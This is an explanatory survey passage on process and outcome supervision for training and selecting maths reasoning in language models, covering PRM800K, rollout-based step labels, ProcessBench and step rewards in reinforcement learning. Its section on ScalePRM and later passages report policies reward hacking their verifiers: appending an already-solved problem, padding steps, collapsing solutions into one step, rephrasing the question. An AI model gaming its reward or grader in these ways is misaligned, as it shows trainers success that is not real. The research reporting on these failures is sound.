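Uesato and colleagues also compared each reward model's predictions with outcome labels and human step labels on 913 steps. The ORM agreed with the outcome labels 77% of the time and with the human step labels 85% of the time, though it was trained only on outcome labels. They suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler for the model than checking the final answer by working it out internally.

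The ORM's closer agreement with the human step labels could partly be an artefact of timing. If a solution goes wrong at step four, a sensible predictor still gives it a high score after two good steps, because the error hasn't appeared yet. That score matches the step label but not the outcome label, which marks the solution as failed. This can't happen at the last step, where the two labels differ only if the answer is right and the working is wrong. When the team checked the last step separately, the ORM still agreed more with the human labels, so it does seem to have learned something about reasoning.

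This would explain why selecting with an ORM reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% in the process-trained model. Trace error is measured only on solutions with the right answer, so a reward model that was only good at guessing answers wouldn't have helped much. It would also explain why the outcome-trained model's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when an ORM's scores replaced the answer key in training, with no human step labels. Uesato and colleagues call this training method learning from emulated process feedback.

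The step labels themselves added little. When used to choose solutions, the PRM beat the ORM by 0.7 points on final answers and 0.9 points on trace error, well within the disagreement between raters. The DeepMind team also used the PRM as a source of reward, treating each reasoning step as a separate episode. The policy wrote 96 versions of the next step, and the team kept the one the PRM scored highest and continued from there. The policy then learned to imitate the results, and it did about as well as a policy trained on whole solutions picked by an ORM.

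Uesato and colleagues warned against applying the finding to other subjects. In maths, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards right steps. That needn't hold where bad behaviour can be rewarded, as when an assistant gets better ratings by nudging its users' preferences.

### What OpenAI's labellers marked

OpenAI's study, published in May 2023, used far more labels and harder problems, taken from MATH, a collection of competition questions. According to Lightman (2023), in the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, the best score on MATH was 6.9% when the dataset came out and 50.3% before GPT-4. Lightman considered GSM8K more or less solved, since GPT-4 got about 92% of it right.

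A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled about a million steps in 100,000 of them. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, the team trained its PRM on about 800,000 labels, which gave the published dataset its name, PRM800K. One solution in the dataset is for the problem of finding the largest number that divides both 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The first two steps restate the problem and suggest splitting the numbers into prime factors, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeller marked it negative, rated four alternative versions of that step and stopped, after about four and a half minutes in total. The rest of the solution, which ended in 320,000 instead of 40,000, has no labels.

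Labellers were to mark a step positive only if it was true, fit the steps before it, was something a smart person might reasonably try, and could be checked in about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator or a quick web search. If checking a step needed pen and paper, they were to mark it negative even if it was true, because the model hadn't explained it well enough. Neutral marks were for steps that were correct but added nothing, such as "Good job!". For a question about the last digit of 2^10000, working out the first few powers was useful, but by about the tenth the model was stalling, and labellers were to mark the step neutral.

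These labels measure correctness, clarity and progress. OpenAI's labellers could mark a step as positive even if the approach later failed, as long as the dead end wasn't obvious at the time, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from false starts. DeepMind's labellers would have marked the same step as a major mistake if the model had to undo it to make progress. Neither group of labellers judged whether they wanted the overall plan to go ahead. Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's 2014 proposal, rated an action by everything he expected to follow from it, but a line of algebra has few consequences beyond the solution.

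### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

OpenAI's team tested its reward models on 500 problems from the official MATH test set, after moving the other 4,500 into the training data. The team used best-of-N selection. For each problem, a fixed version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a program checked its final answer.

| Method of choosing | Correct final answers |
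|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| PRM | 78.2% |

The PRM solved about 29 more problems than the ORM, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. These scores are from 2023 and are now useful only for comparing the methods.

None of the reward models was used to train the model that wrote the solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* says that its team didn't try to improve that model with reinforcement learning, and that "process supervision" in the paper refers to how the reward model learned. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), gives a different impression. It opens by saying that OpenAI had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and claims that this benefits alignment because it directly trains the model to reason in ways people endorse. The experiment showed only that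 a PRM was better at picking solutions from a large set.

The DeepMind team had trained its policy on PRM scores, but on easier problems and with far fewer labels.

### Where the PRM's advantage came from

The comparison with the ORM was imperfect because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set held 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM's. The PRM's solutions were chosen by *active learning*, a method of picking the most informative examples to label. The OpenAI team repeatedly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly with the current PRM, sent them to the labellers, and retrained the PRM on the results. False positives, solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, could also make outcome supervision look worse here than it would in a subject where lucky answers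 are rare.

Paying people to label everything again would have cost too much, so the team used its large PRM as the labeller for much smaller models. It trained three kinds of small reward model:

- an ORM that learned from the answer key
- an ORM that learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which removed many of the false positives
- a PRM that learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step

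ORMs trained on labels from the large PRM did better than ORMs trained on final-answer checks, so false positives explain part of the gap between outcome and process supervision. The small PRM did better than both at every training set size. "Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the rest of the gap to the PRM's denser feedback. An ORM that sees a failed solution has to work out which step was wrong, and the paper suggests it might catch up with much more data. The small models learned from the large PRM's labels, so the result depends on that model being a fair stand-in for human labelers. The final evaluation still used the answer key, which the large PRM couldn't influence.

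The team used the same stand-in labeller to test active learning, in which they chose convincing wrong solutions to label. Choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. In his talk, Lightman described the improvement in accuracy as small.

Active learning left PRM800K with relatively few examples of bad reasoning that ends in the right answer, because most of the solutions that the labellers saw had wrong final answers. The score doesn't reflect this shortage. Checking the final answer can't detect such reasoning, and DeepMind's raters found it the hardest to judge. The large PRM must have learned to detect some of it from mistakes in failed solutions, because its judgments improved the small ORM.

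### Why the two studies seem to disagree

DeepMind found that process and outcome supervision gave nearly the same final-answer error, while OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision. Part of the conflict arises because DeepMind's figures of 23.5% and 22.3% compare two ways of training the policy, which OpenAI's team did not study. DeepMind also compared its ORM and PRM as ways of choosing solutions, which matches OpenAI's comparison, and found errors of 14.8% and 14.1%. The PRM did better, but only by about nine problems out of 1,319.

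Lightman and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the scale of labelling. Their small-model experiments suggest that a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision lead to similar results, and that process supervision pulls ahead as the number of step labels grows. The amounts of training data fit this explanation. DeepMind's ORM could learn from 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000, while its PRM had 1,560, a ratio of about 440 to 1. For OpenAI's large models the ratio was about 16 to 1. DeepMind's PRM also started as a copy of the ORM and was then gently adjusted using its few step labels. Such similar models would probably score alike even if step labels were very valuable.

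Scale can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's team also changed the problems and the model. On GSM8K the ORM already agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, so training on those labels could add less. On MATH, false positives hurt the ORM, and removing them narrowed the gap without adding any solutions. Some of the difference could therefore arise because the two kinds of supervision agree unusually well on DeepMind's problems, a possibility DeepMind warned about. Neither team ran the direct test, which would be to collect many more step labels on GSM8K and see whether the PRM outperforms the ORM.

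The studies also judged success differently. DeepMind's strongest evidence for process supervision was the lower trace error, but OpenAI's team graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Its 78.2% may therefore include some solutions that, like the one about the face masks, reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

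## Step labels computed from final answers

Step labels from people are expensive, and harder problems need annotators with rarer skills. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba hired people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in solutions to problems up to Olympiad level. The annotators hesitated so much that the team gave them reference solutions. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed.

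An answer key is much cheaper than human step labels, and most maths datasets already include one. From 2022, researchers found several ways to label every step of a solution from the key. Although nobody had read the steps used for training, they mostly still called the resulting model a process reward model (PRM).

### Matching steps against successful solutions

In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) sampled many solutions to each training question and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. In each wrong-answer solution, they labeled steps correct until the first one with no equivalent in any right-answer solution, then labeled that step and all later ones wrong. For example, if the right-answer solutions calculate 7, then 9, then 18, and another solution calculates 7, 9 and 8, its first two steps are labeled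 correct and its third wrong. For questions without numbers, they used a separate language model to judge whether two steps were equivalent.

The full system solved 83.2% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against a previous best of 74.4%. Little of the gain came from the step labels, which changed accuracy by +0.3, +1.3 and −0.8 points with three different language models. The rest came from more varied prompts and a weighted vote. The labels slightly improved the working. Among solutions with right answers, human readers found unnecessary steps in 31% of those chosen without step labels and 20% of those chosen with them.

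The rule marks a valid but unusual step as wrong if none of the sampled solutions used it.

### Continuing from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, borrowed a method from game-playing programs, which can estimate how good a position is by playing on from it many times. They defined the quality of a reasoning step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, a language model called the *completer* continues the solution N times from that step, and a program compares each final answer with the key. The continuations are *rollouts*, and they give two kinds of label:

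hard label: y_t = 1 if at least one of the N continuations reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

soft label: y_t = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions. They trained on hard labels because soft ones did about as well and needed changes to the model. In their main test, a PRM chose among 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct answer 44.5% of the time, against 40.4% for an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). The difference was smaller when another model wrote the solutions, with 47.0% for the PRM and 45.3% for the ORM. Using the PRM's scores as rewards to train a small model raised its GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, while using an ORM's scores raised it to 81.8%.

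To check the labels themselves, the team marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Labels based on matching agreed with the human marks about 75% of the time at best, and hard rollout labels agreed up to 86% of the time. That best figure came with four continuations, and more made it worse. The reason is easy to see in a formula. If *r* is the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, the hard label is 1 with probability

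P(y_t = 1) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Suppose the completer reaches the right answer 20% of the time from one wrong step, and 10% of the time from one correct step in a hard problem. With four continuations, the wrong step passes 59% of the time and the correct step fails 66% of the time. With eight, the wrong step passes 83% of the time and the correct one fails 43% of the time. Adding continuations therefore mislabels fewer correct steps but more wrong ones. In a related result, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of PRMs for problems that mix text and images, finds that positive labels are least reliable when only a few continuations succeeded.

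### One solution, labelled four ways

Suppose a bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, and someone draws two without replacement. The chance that at least one is red is 9/10, but a model writes the three steps below and answers 3/5. Its mistake is in step 2, which counts only the draws where the first ball is red. The rollout counts are illustrative.

| Step | Right answers in 8 continuations | Human checker | Hard rollout label | Soft rollout label | Final-answer label |
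|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the chance of exactly one red to the chance of two reds | 0 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Exactly one red: 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10 | 2 | wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3. Two reds: 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, so the answer is 3/10 + 3/10 = 3/5 | 0 | no label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 is correct but leads to an awkward calculation, and subtracting the chance of two blues, 1/10, from 1 would be easier. All eight continuations from step 1 fail because the completer omits the case where the red ball comes second. After step 2, two continuations happen to check the result against the chance of two blues and recover. Step 3 finishes the solution, so every continuation after it keeps the answer 3/5.

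Only the human checker locates the mistake correctly. The hard labels are wrong about both step 1 and step 2, and the soft labels rank the wrong step above the correct one. The final-answer label correctly marks step 2 as wrong, but only because it marks the whole solution wrong. Matching numbers against solutions that reach the right answer wouldn't help either, because 3/10 also appears in those solutions, as the chance of two reds.

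The hard labels also contradict each other. Any solution that reaches the right answer from step 2 includes step 1, so the right answer was also reachable from step 1, even though all eight attempts from there failed. If the completer had a 15% chance of succeeding from step 1, eight attempts in a row would fail 27% of the time.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this *under-estimation*, because the rollouts put the first mistake too early. If one continuation from step 1 had succeeded, the hard labels would have been 1, 1 and 0, putting the first mistake too late, at step 3, which is *over-estimation*. Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels from four models with the expert labels in ProcessBench. Under-estimation was concentrated in questions that the completer usually got wrong. For the more capable models, over-estimation was concentrated in questions they usually got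 right, because they could recover from a mistake. A stronger completer therefore replaces some under-estimation with over-estimation. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls a version of this problem "reflection-induced overestimation" and describes rollout labels as highly sensitive to the model that produces them.

### Searching for the first mistake

Rollouts take computing time, and running eight from each step of a ten-step solution requires 80. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced the number of rollouts with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. Since a PRM only needs labels up to the first mistake, OmegaPRM looks for that mistake by repeatedly halving the part of the solution it searches.

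For an eight-step solution, a binary search might first sample continuations from step 4. If any succeeds, it takes the first four steps as correct and tries step 6. If a continuation from step 6 succeeds, it tries step 7, and if all of those fail, it marks step 7 as the first mistake. With eight continuations per test, this takes 24 continuations instead of the 64 needed to test every step. With *k* continuations per test and *M* steps, the number of continuations grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*.

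The search is only as accurate as the labels it uses. On the ball problem, it would start at step 2, find two successes and place the error at step 3.

OmegaPRM also keeps every continuation and searches many of them for mistakes in turn, so the solutions to one question form a branching tree. To choose which continuation to search next, it combines a bonus for parts of the tree it has visited little with the score

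Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) × β^(len(r)/L)

where MC(s) is the share of continuations from position *s* that succeeded, and len(r) is the length of continuation *r* in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500. A 500-token continuation that failed from a position with seven successes in eight scores about 0.83, and one that failed from a position with one success in eight scores about 0.49. The search therefore concentrates on mistakes the model could easily have avoided. OpenAI's team had a similar aim when it sent its labellers convincing wrong solutions.

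To limit mislabelling, Luo and colleagues had the model answer each question 32 times and dropped any question that it always or never got right. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the plain method produced 200,000. The team trained on 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's labels. With the resulting reward model, a version of Google's Gemini Pro rose from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems. Most of that rise didn't need a reward model, since a simple majority vote among 64 solutions scored 67.2%. A vote weighted by a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 67.6%, nine problems behind OmegaPRM.

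### Rewarding progress

A rollout label measures how promising a solution looks after a step, which depends partly on how promising it looked before the step. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in another solution raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. The first step gets the higher soft label even though it made its solution less likely to succeed.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed to reward the change instead:

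A_t = Q(x_1, …, x_t) − Q(x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here Q is the chance of reaching the right answer from the steps so far. For the first step, the second term is the chance given the question alone. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the *advantage*. The harmful step now gets −0.05 and the helpful one +0.20.

For the ball problem, assume that the completer solves it half the time when it starts from the question. The rewards for the three steps are then −0.5, +0.25 and −0.25. The step with the mistake is the only one with a positive reward. The rewards add up to −0.5, and this is no accident, because the terms in between cancel in any solution:

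A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − Q(question)

The progress rewards for a solution add up to the outcome reward minus a constant. If the estimates are accurate, these rewards divide the outcome among the steps and add no separate assessment of step quality.

Setlur and colleagues point out that if they measured progress by the chance of success of the model under training, standard reinforcement learning would make exactly the same update as with the outcome reward alone. They therefore measure it with a different model, the *prover*, and add the result to the outcome reward. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and keep a right answer if there is one, which turns a chance of success of Q into 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If two steps have chances of 0.1 and 0.3, K = 4 raises them to 0.34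 and 0.76, which doubles the gap between them. With K = 32, both are close to 1 and the gap shrinks to 0.03, so the prover's chance of success barely separates the better step from the worse one.

In their experiments, searching with these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM. Training with the rewards beat training on outcomes alone by more than 7%, with about a sixth as many samples. But models trained on a strong prover's chance of success, instead of on progress, learned to only rephrase the question. This earned a high reward because a strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question.

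Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should help to maximise right final answers. They attribute a different view to Uesato's and Lightman's teams, that step rewards should measure whether each step is correct or relevant. Setlur's team argues that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, and that training shouldn't discourage these if they help.

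### Comparing the labels with expert judgement

Early evidence for computed labels came mostly from final-answer accuracy. Wang's and Luo's teams both reported that their PRMs chose right answers more often than a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang's team cautioned that OpenAI's labels covered solutions by a different model, GPT-4, and that its own dataset was four times larger.

A count of right answers can't show whether a PRM recognises bad reasoning, so ProcessBench tests that directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 different models, and the task is to name the first wrong step or to say that there is none. Zheng and colleagues ignore later steps because their correctness is often debatable. Step 3 of the ball solution, for example, adds correctly but adds a wrong number. Their annotations also show how often a right answer hides a mistake:

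| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad level) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8% |

Uesato and colleagues had warned that right answers might not imply right steps in subjects other than maths. On hard enough problems, right answers don't imply right steps in maths either. Rollout labels depend on this link, because a continuation counts as a success if it reaches the right answer, even if its steps are wrong.

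In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the same Alibaba group trained PRMs on three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench and on choosing between solutions. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that approves everything scores 0. The last column gives the average share of correct answers across seven problem sets when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

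| Source of the labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model asked to judge each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (OpenAI's labels) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three PRMs rank in opposite order on the two tests. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote scored 66.2%, beating all three. The gaps on ProcessBench are much larger. The PRM trained on human labels also used different training solutions, so the labels alone may not explain its gap from the others. The PRMs in the first two rows were trained on identical solutions, so the six-point gap between them comes from the labelling. Rollout labels did best on the easy problems, scoring 74.0 on GSM8K against 68.2 for human labels, but did far worse on the hardest, scoring 19.8 on Omni-MATH against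 44.3.

The 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are the most telling cases, because judging the process and judging the outcome must give different results. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four sources. The same model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

They also found signs that some PRMs were mainly checking answers. For several PRMs, the lowest score in a solution fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. PRMs trained on rollouts were best at choosing solutions when the team used only the last score. This makes sense if each score predicts the final result, since the last prediction is based on the most information. Rollout scores are repeated forecasts of one event, so it is a mistake to multiply them the way OpenAI's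 team multiplied its own scores.

Developers can clean up the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the language model acting as judge agreed on the location of the first mistake. The remaining data, about 40% of the total, trained a PRM about as good as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels alone. Their final PRMs, trained on larger datasets filtered the same way, scored 73.5 and 78.3. This method again relies on a rater that reads the steps, though the rater is now a model. Ding and colleagues used no judge. They adjusted each label for how often the completer solved the question from scratch, and allowed for errors in the steps just before the apparent mistake, which raised the F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. However, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a PRM trained on machine-made pseudo-labels,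 and concludes that process annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

### Forecasts of the outcome

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM from a *value model*, which predicts whether the solution will succeed from the current step. They argue that training on rollouts produces a value model, even if it is called a PRM.

A PRM trained on soft rollout labels closely resembles an ORM, since both estimate the chance of a right answer given the steps so far. An ORM's step labels all come from the outcome of one solution, while a soft rollout label averages the outcomes of eight rollouts from the same point, which makes it less noisy. When Zhang and colleagues applied a large ORM to each partial solution in turn, it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, close to the 40.1 of the PRM trained on rollouts, though the ORM had about ten times as many parameters.

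Process supervision can take consequences into account without becoming outcome supervision. Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's 2014 proposal, considered consequences but relied on his own forecasts of them. A rollout label is based on what happened when a model continued from the step, whether or not anyone would have expected that result or can explain it.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that OmegaPRM needs questions with known answers, so it can't be used for the open-ended tasks for which Ought had wanted process supervision. Rollout labels also reward steps that succeed for reasons no overseer understands. For this reason, MONA, a later safety proposal built on approval, excludes labels derived from outcomes.

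## Step-level rewards in the training of reasoning models

When a process reward model (PRM) is used to train the policy, and not just to choose among its answers, the policy can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the most harmful mistake is approving a plausible but wrong step, because the policy can then learn to reason that way. The paper proposes training PRMs to rank correct steps above wrong ones instead of fitting each label separately.

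### How a policy fooled its verifier

In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter verifier language model judged each step of a maths solution, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The 7-billion-parameter policy received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

Without formatting rules, the policy attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem it could already solve. The verifier judged the added problem and gave full marks. With two versions of the verifier, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training updates, while accuracy on competition maths fell to almost zero. The team stopped this by giving no reward to responses with more than one answer or with anything after the answer.

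Rewarding the steps directly caused other trouble. One formula gave part of the reward for the share of steps that the verifier accepted:

reward = 0.4 × (accepted steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

Suppose a solution with a wrong answer has 19 steps and the verifier accepts 15. It earns 0.4 × 15/19, or about 0.32. If the policy adds 20 trivial steps, the verifier accepts 35 of 39 and the reward rises to about 0.36, though the answer is still wrong. In the actual run, a problem that took the policy 19 steps at update 80 took 39 by update 270, because the policy had broken simple additions into several calculations.

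Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each and a single correct step earned 1. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, whereas the other formula, with the same verifier, had encouraged very long solutions.

Rahman and colleagues also tried training without a verifier. The policy wrote 16 solutions, and the most common answer served as the answer key. This worked at first, but after about 150 updates the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

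### Why DeepSeek trained on checkable answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided these problems in its best-known reasoning model by not rewarding steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone on maths, coding and logic problems. Programs compared its final answers with a key or ran its code against tests. It was also rewarded for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Its score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

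Training took 10,400 updates on 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. A PRM would have had to judge the steps in all of them, which would have given the policy many chances to find the PRM's mistakes.

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project but dropped them for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, Guo and colleagues write that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up takes computing power and complicates training.

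The DeepSeek-R1 team agreed that PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found their benefit in large-scale training small relative to the extra computation. The team cautioned that its failure doesn't show that PRMs can't work. Its account of the attempt contains no figures, so it's hard to tell how good its PRM was. The account is useful because the team trained at unusual scale, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

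DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so it rewarded R1-Zero's results and left the reasoning free. Ought, by contrast, had wanted a system made of steps that people understand. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. This reward, computed by a simple program, is a mild form of process supervision, and it slightly lowered performance.

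For requests without an answer key, DeepSeek used learned reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

Developers of some other models have disclosed training them on results that a program can check. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the coding model DeepCoder-14B was trained on 24,000 problems with at least five tests each. Reinforcement learning for INTELLECT-3, a larger model, included 8,600 programming problems with up to 15 tests each.

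### Verifiers that explain before they judge

To get around the shortage of labels, Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They trained their verifier on these votes, without human labels or answer keys. When they marked 788 steps by hand, the majority vote matched their marks on 89% of the steps, while a single check matched on 76%.

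If the 16 checks made independent mistakes, a majority vote among checks that are each right 76% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model often repeats the same mistake. Extra checks can't remove a shared mistake, and a policy trained on the verifier may learn to exploit it.

One version of the verifier only marked each step as correct or incorrect, while another wrote an explanation before each mark. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems after training with each reward.

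| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Answer key | 43.9% |
| Verifier without explanations | 44.1% |
| Verifier with explanations | 47.4% |

The verifier with explanations did 3.5 points better than the answer key. On the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, that lead was a single problem. The lead seems to be more than luck, because it averaged 3.7 points when the team scored 16 answers to every problem instead of one.

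The verifier without explanations was slightly better at finding wrong steps in ProcessBench, scoring 67.5 against 65.7, so the higher score on a fixed set of solutions didn't predict which verifier would train the policy better. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in training to richer feedback. But the policy received only one number from either verifier, so the explanations could only have helped by making that number more accurate or harder to exploit.

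That number scored the whole solution, and every token in the solution got the same credit. In this respect the verifier worked like an outcome reward model (ORM) that reads the working. The team got its best result by also using the step judgements to withhold credit from correct steps in failed solutions and from wrong steps in successful ones. This raised accuracy on three of the problem sets from 41.1% to 44.0%. Without an added penalty, however, the scheme also led to inflated solutions.

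RL Tango (Kaiwen Zha and colleagues, 2025) also uses a verifier that writes out its judgements. It trains the verifier alongside the policy so that the verifier can adapt as the policy changes, but this training requires an answer key. Its reward formula gives 80% of the weight to the verdict and 20% to the steps. The step part divides by the number of steps, and Rahman and colleagues saw the one-step solutions when they used this formula with their own fixed verifier.

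On the five problem sets where both systems have results, RL Tango averages 49.5% and ScalePRM 48.9%. The two teams trained their models separately, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is better.

### Using step scores when every answer is wrong

A final-answer reward teaches nothing about problems that the policy never solves. Both DeepSeek and Rahman's team used a method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of solutions to one question and learns from how they compare:

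A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here r_i is the reward for solution *i*. If four of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the reward has no effect. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. In *VeriGate*'s tests, a 7-billion-parameter model got every attempt wrong on 41.7% of the competition problems in MATH and on 79.2% of a harder set. One pass through the training data barely reduced these shares.

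VeriGate uses the final answer whenever some solutions in the group are right and others wrong. It calls on a PRM only when every solution is wrong. Each step then gets the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps:

c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S

where r_j is now the PRM's score for step *j* and S is the number of steps. VeriGate compares these sums across the group, again by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The table works this out for two failed solutions with made-up scores.

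| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, step 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.55 |
| Solution A, step 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.80 |
| Solution A, step 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| Solution B, step 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.75 |
| Solution B, step 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | +0.40 |
| Solution B, step 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.80 |

The first step scores 0.9 in both solutions, but B's earns about three times as much credit because better steps follow it. Crediting steps this way is useful when a step looks fine by itself but doesn't help solve the problem. But it also gives early steps full credit for later ratings, as a discount factor of γ = 1 would, so it no longer meets the condition that the safety argument for rating single actions depends on.

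Comparing each sum with the group mean prevents the policy from gaining by using a phrase that raises every sum equally, because the mean rises too. A phrase that appears in only one solution would still lift that solution above the others. The formula also seems open to step inflation. If solution B's second step had been split into two steps scoring 0.8 each, the sum for its opening would have been 2.8.

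With training on MATH, VeriGate improved average accuracy on six problem sets by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The baselines included GRPO with final answers alone. The PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH, but on harder problems it gave low scores to many correct solutions. VeriGate depends on the PRM for the questions that are hardest for the policy, where the PRM's scores may well be least accurate.

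### Step labels from a proof checker

A mathematical proof is correct only if every step follows from the ones before it, and it has no final answer to compare with a key, so a final-answer reward can't help. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) took their labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language.

A language model wrote each proof as a series of ordinary sentences, each paired with a formal step in Lean. The model never saw Lean's response, because it would otherwise have repaired the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A second model then judged whether the failure lay in the mathematics or only in the formal code, and it could repair a coding mistake once.

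In one six-step proof, for example, step 5 contained an unjustified claim, so steps 1 to 4 count as correct and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect. The team labelled 10,634 proofs this way, with about 152,000 steps, and trained a verifier that takes only the sentences as input.

On 200 held-out proofs, a 4-billion-parameter verifier labelled every step correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on OpenAI's human labels. The model trained on human labels scored higher on ProcessBench, 83.0 to 74.9, perhaps because the benchmark's short solutions resemble the ones OpenAI's labellers marked. When the new verifier chose among 16 proofs of an Olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, a small gain over the 32.4% for a random choice.

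Lean checks the formal step exactly, but the sentence beside it may be sound even if the formal step fails. In an audit, an AI judge reviewed 30 failing steps from each of several classes of error. It judged most of the steps that failed because of the formal code to be mathematically sound, and the team removed those classes. In the two largest classes of mathematical error, which stayed in the data, it judged 13 of the 30 steps sound. Some of the negative labels are therefore probably wrong.

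The team also trained the same small model to solve maths problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score at checking proofs barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%. Guo and colleagues had reported that R1-Zero began to check its own work during training on final answers. The smaller experiment suggests that a model that does this may still not be able to check someone else's proof.

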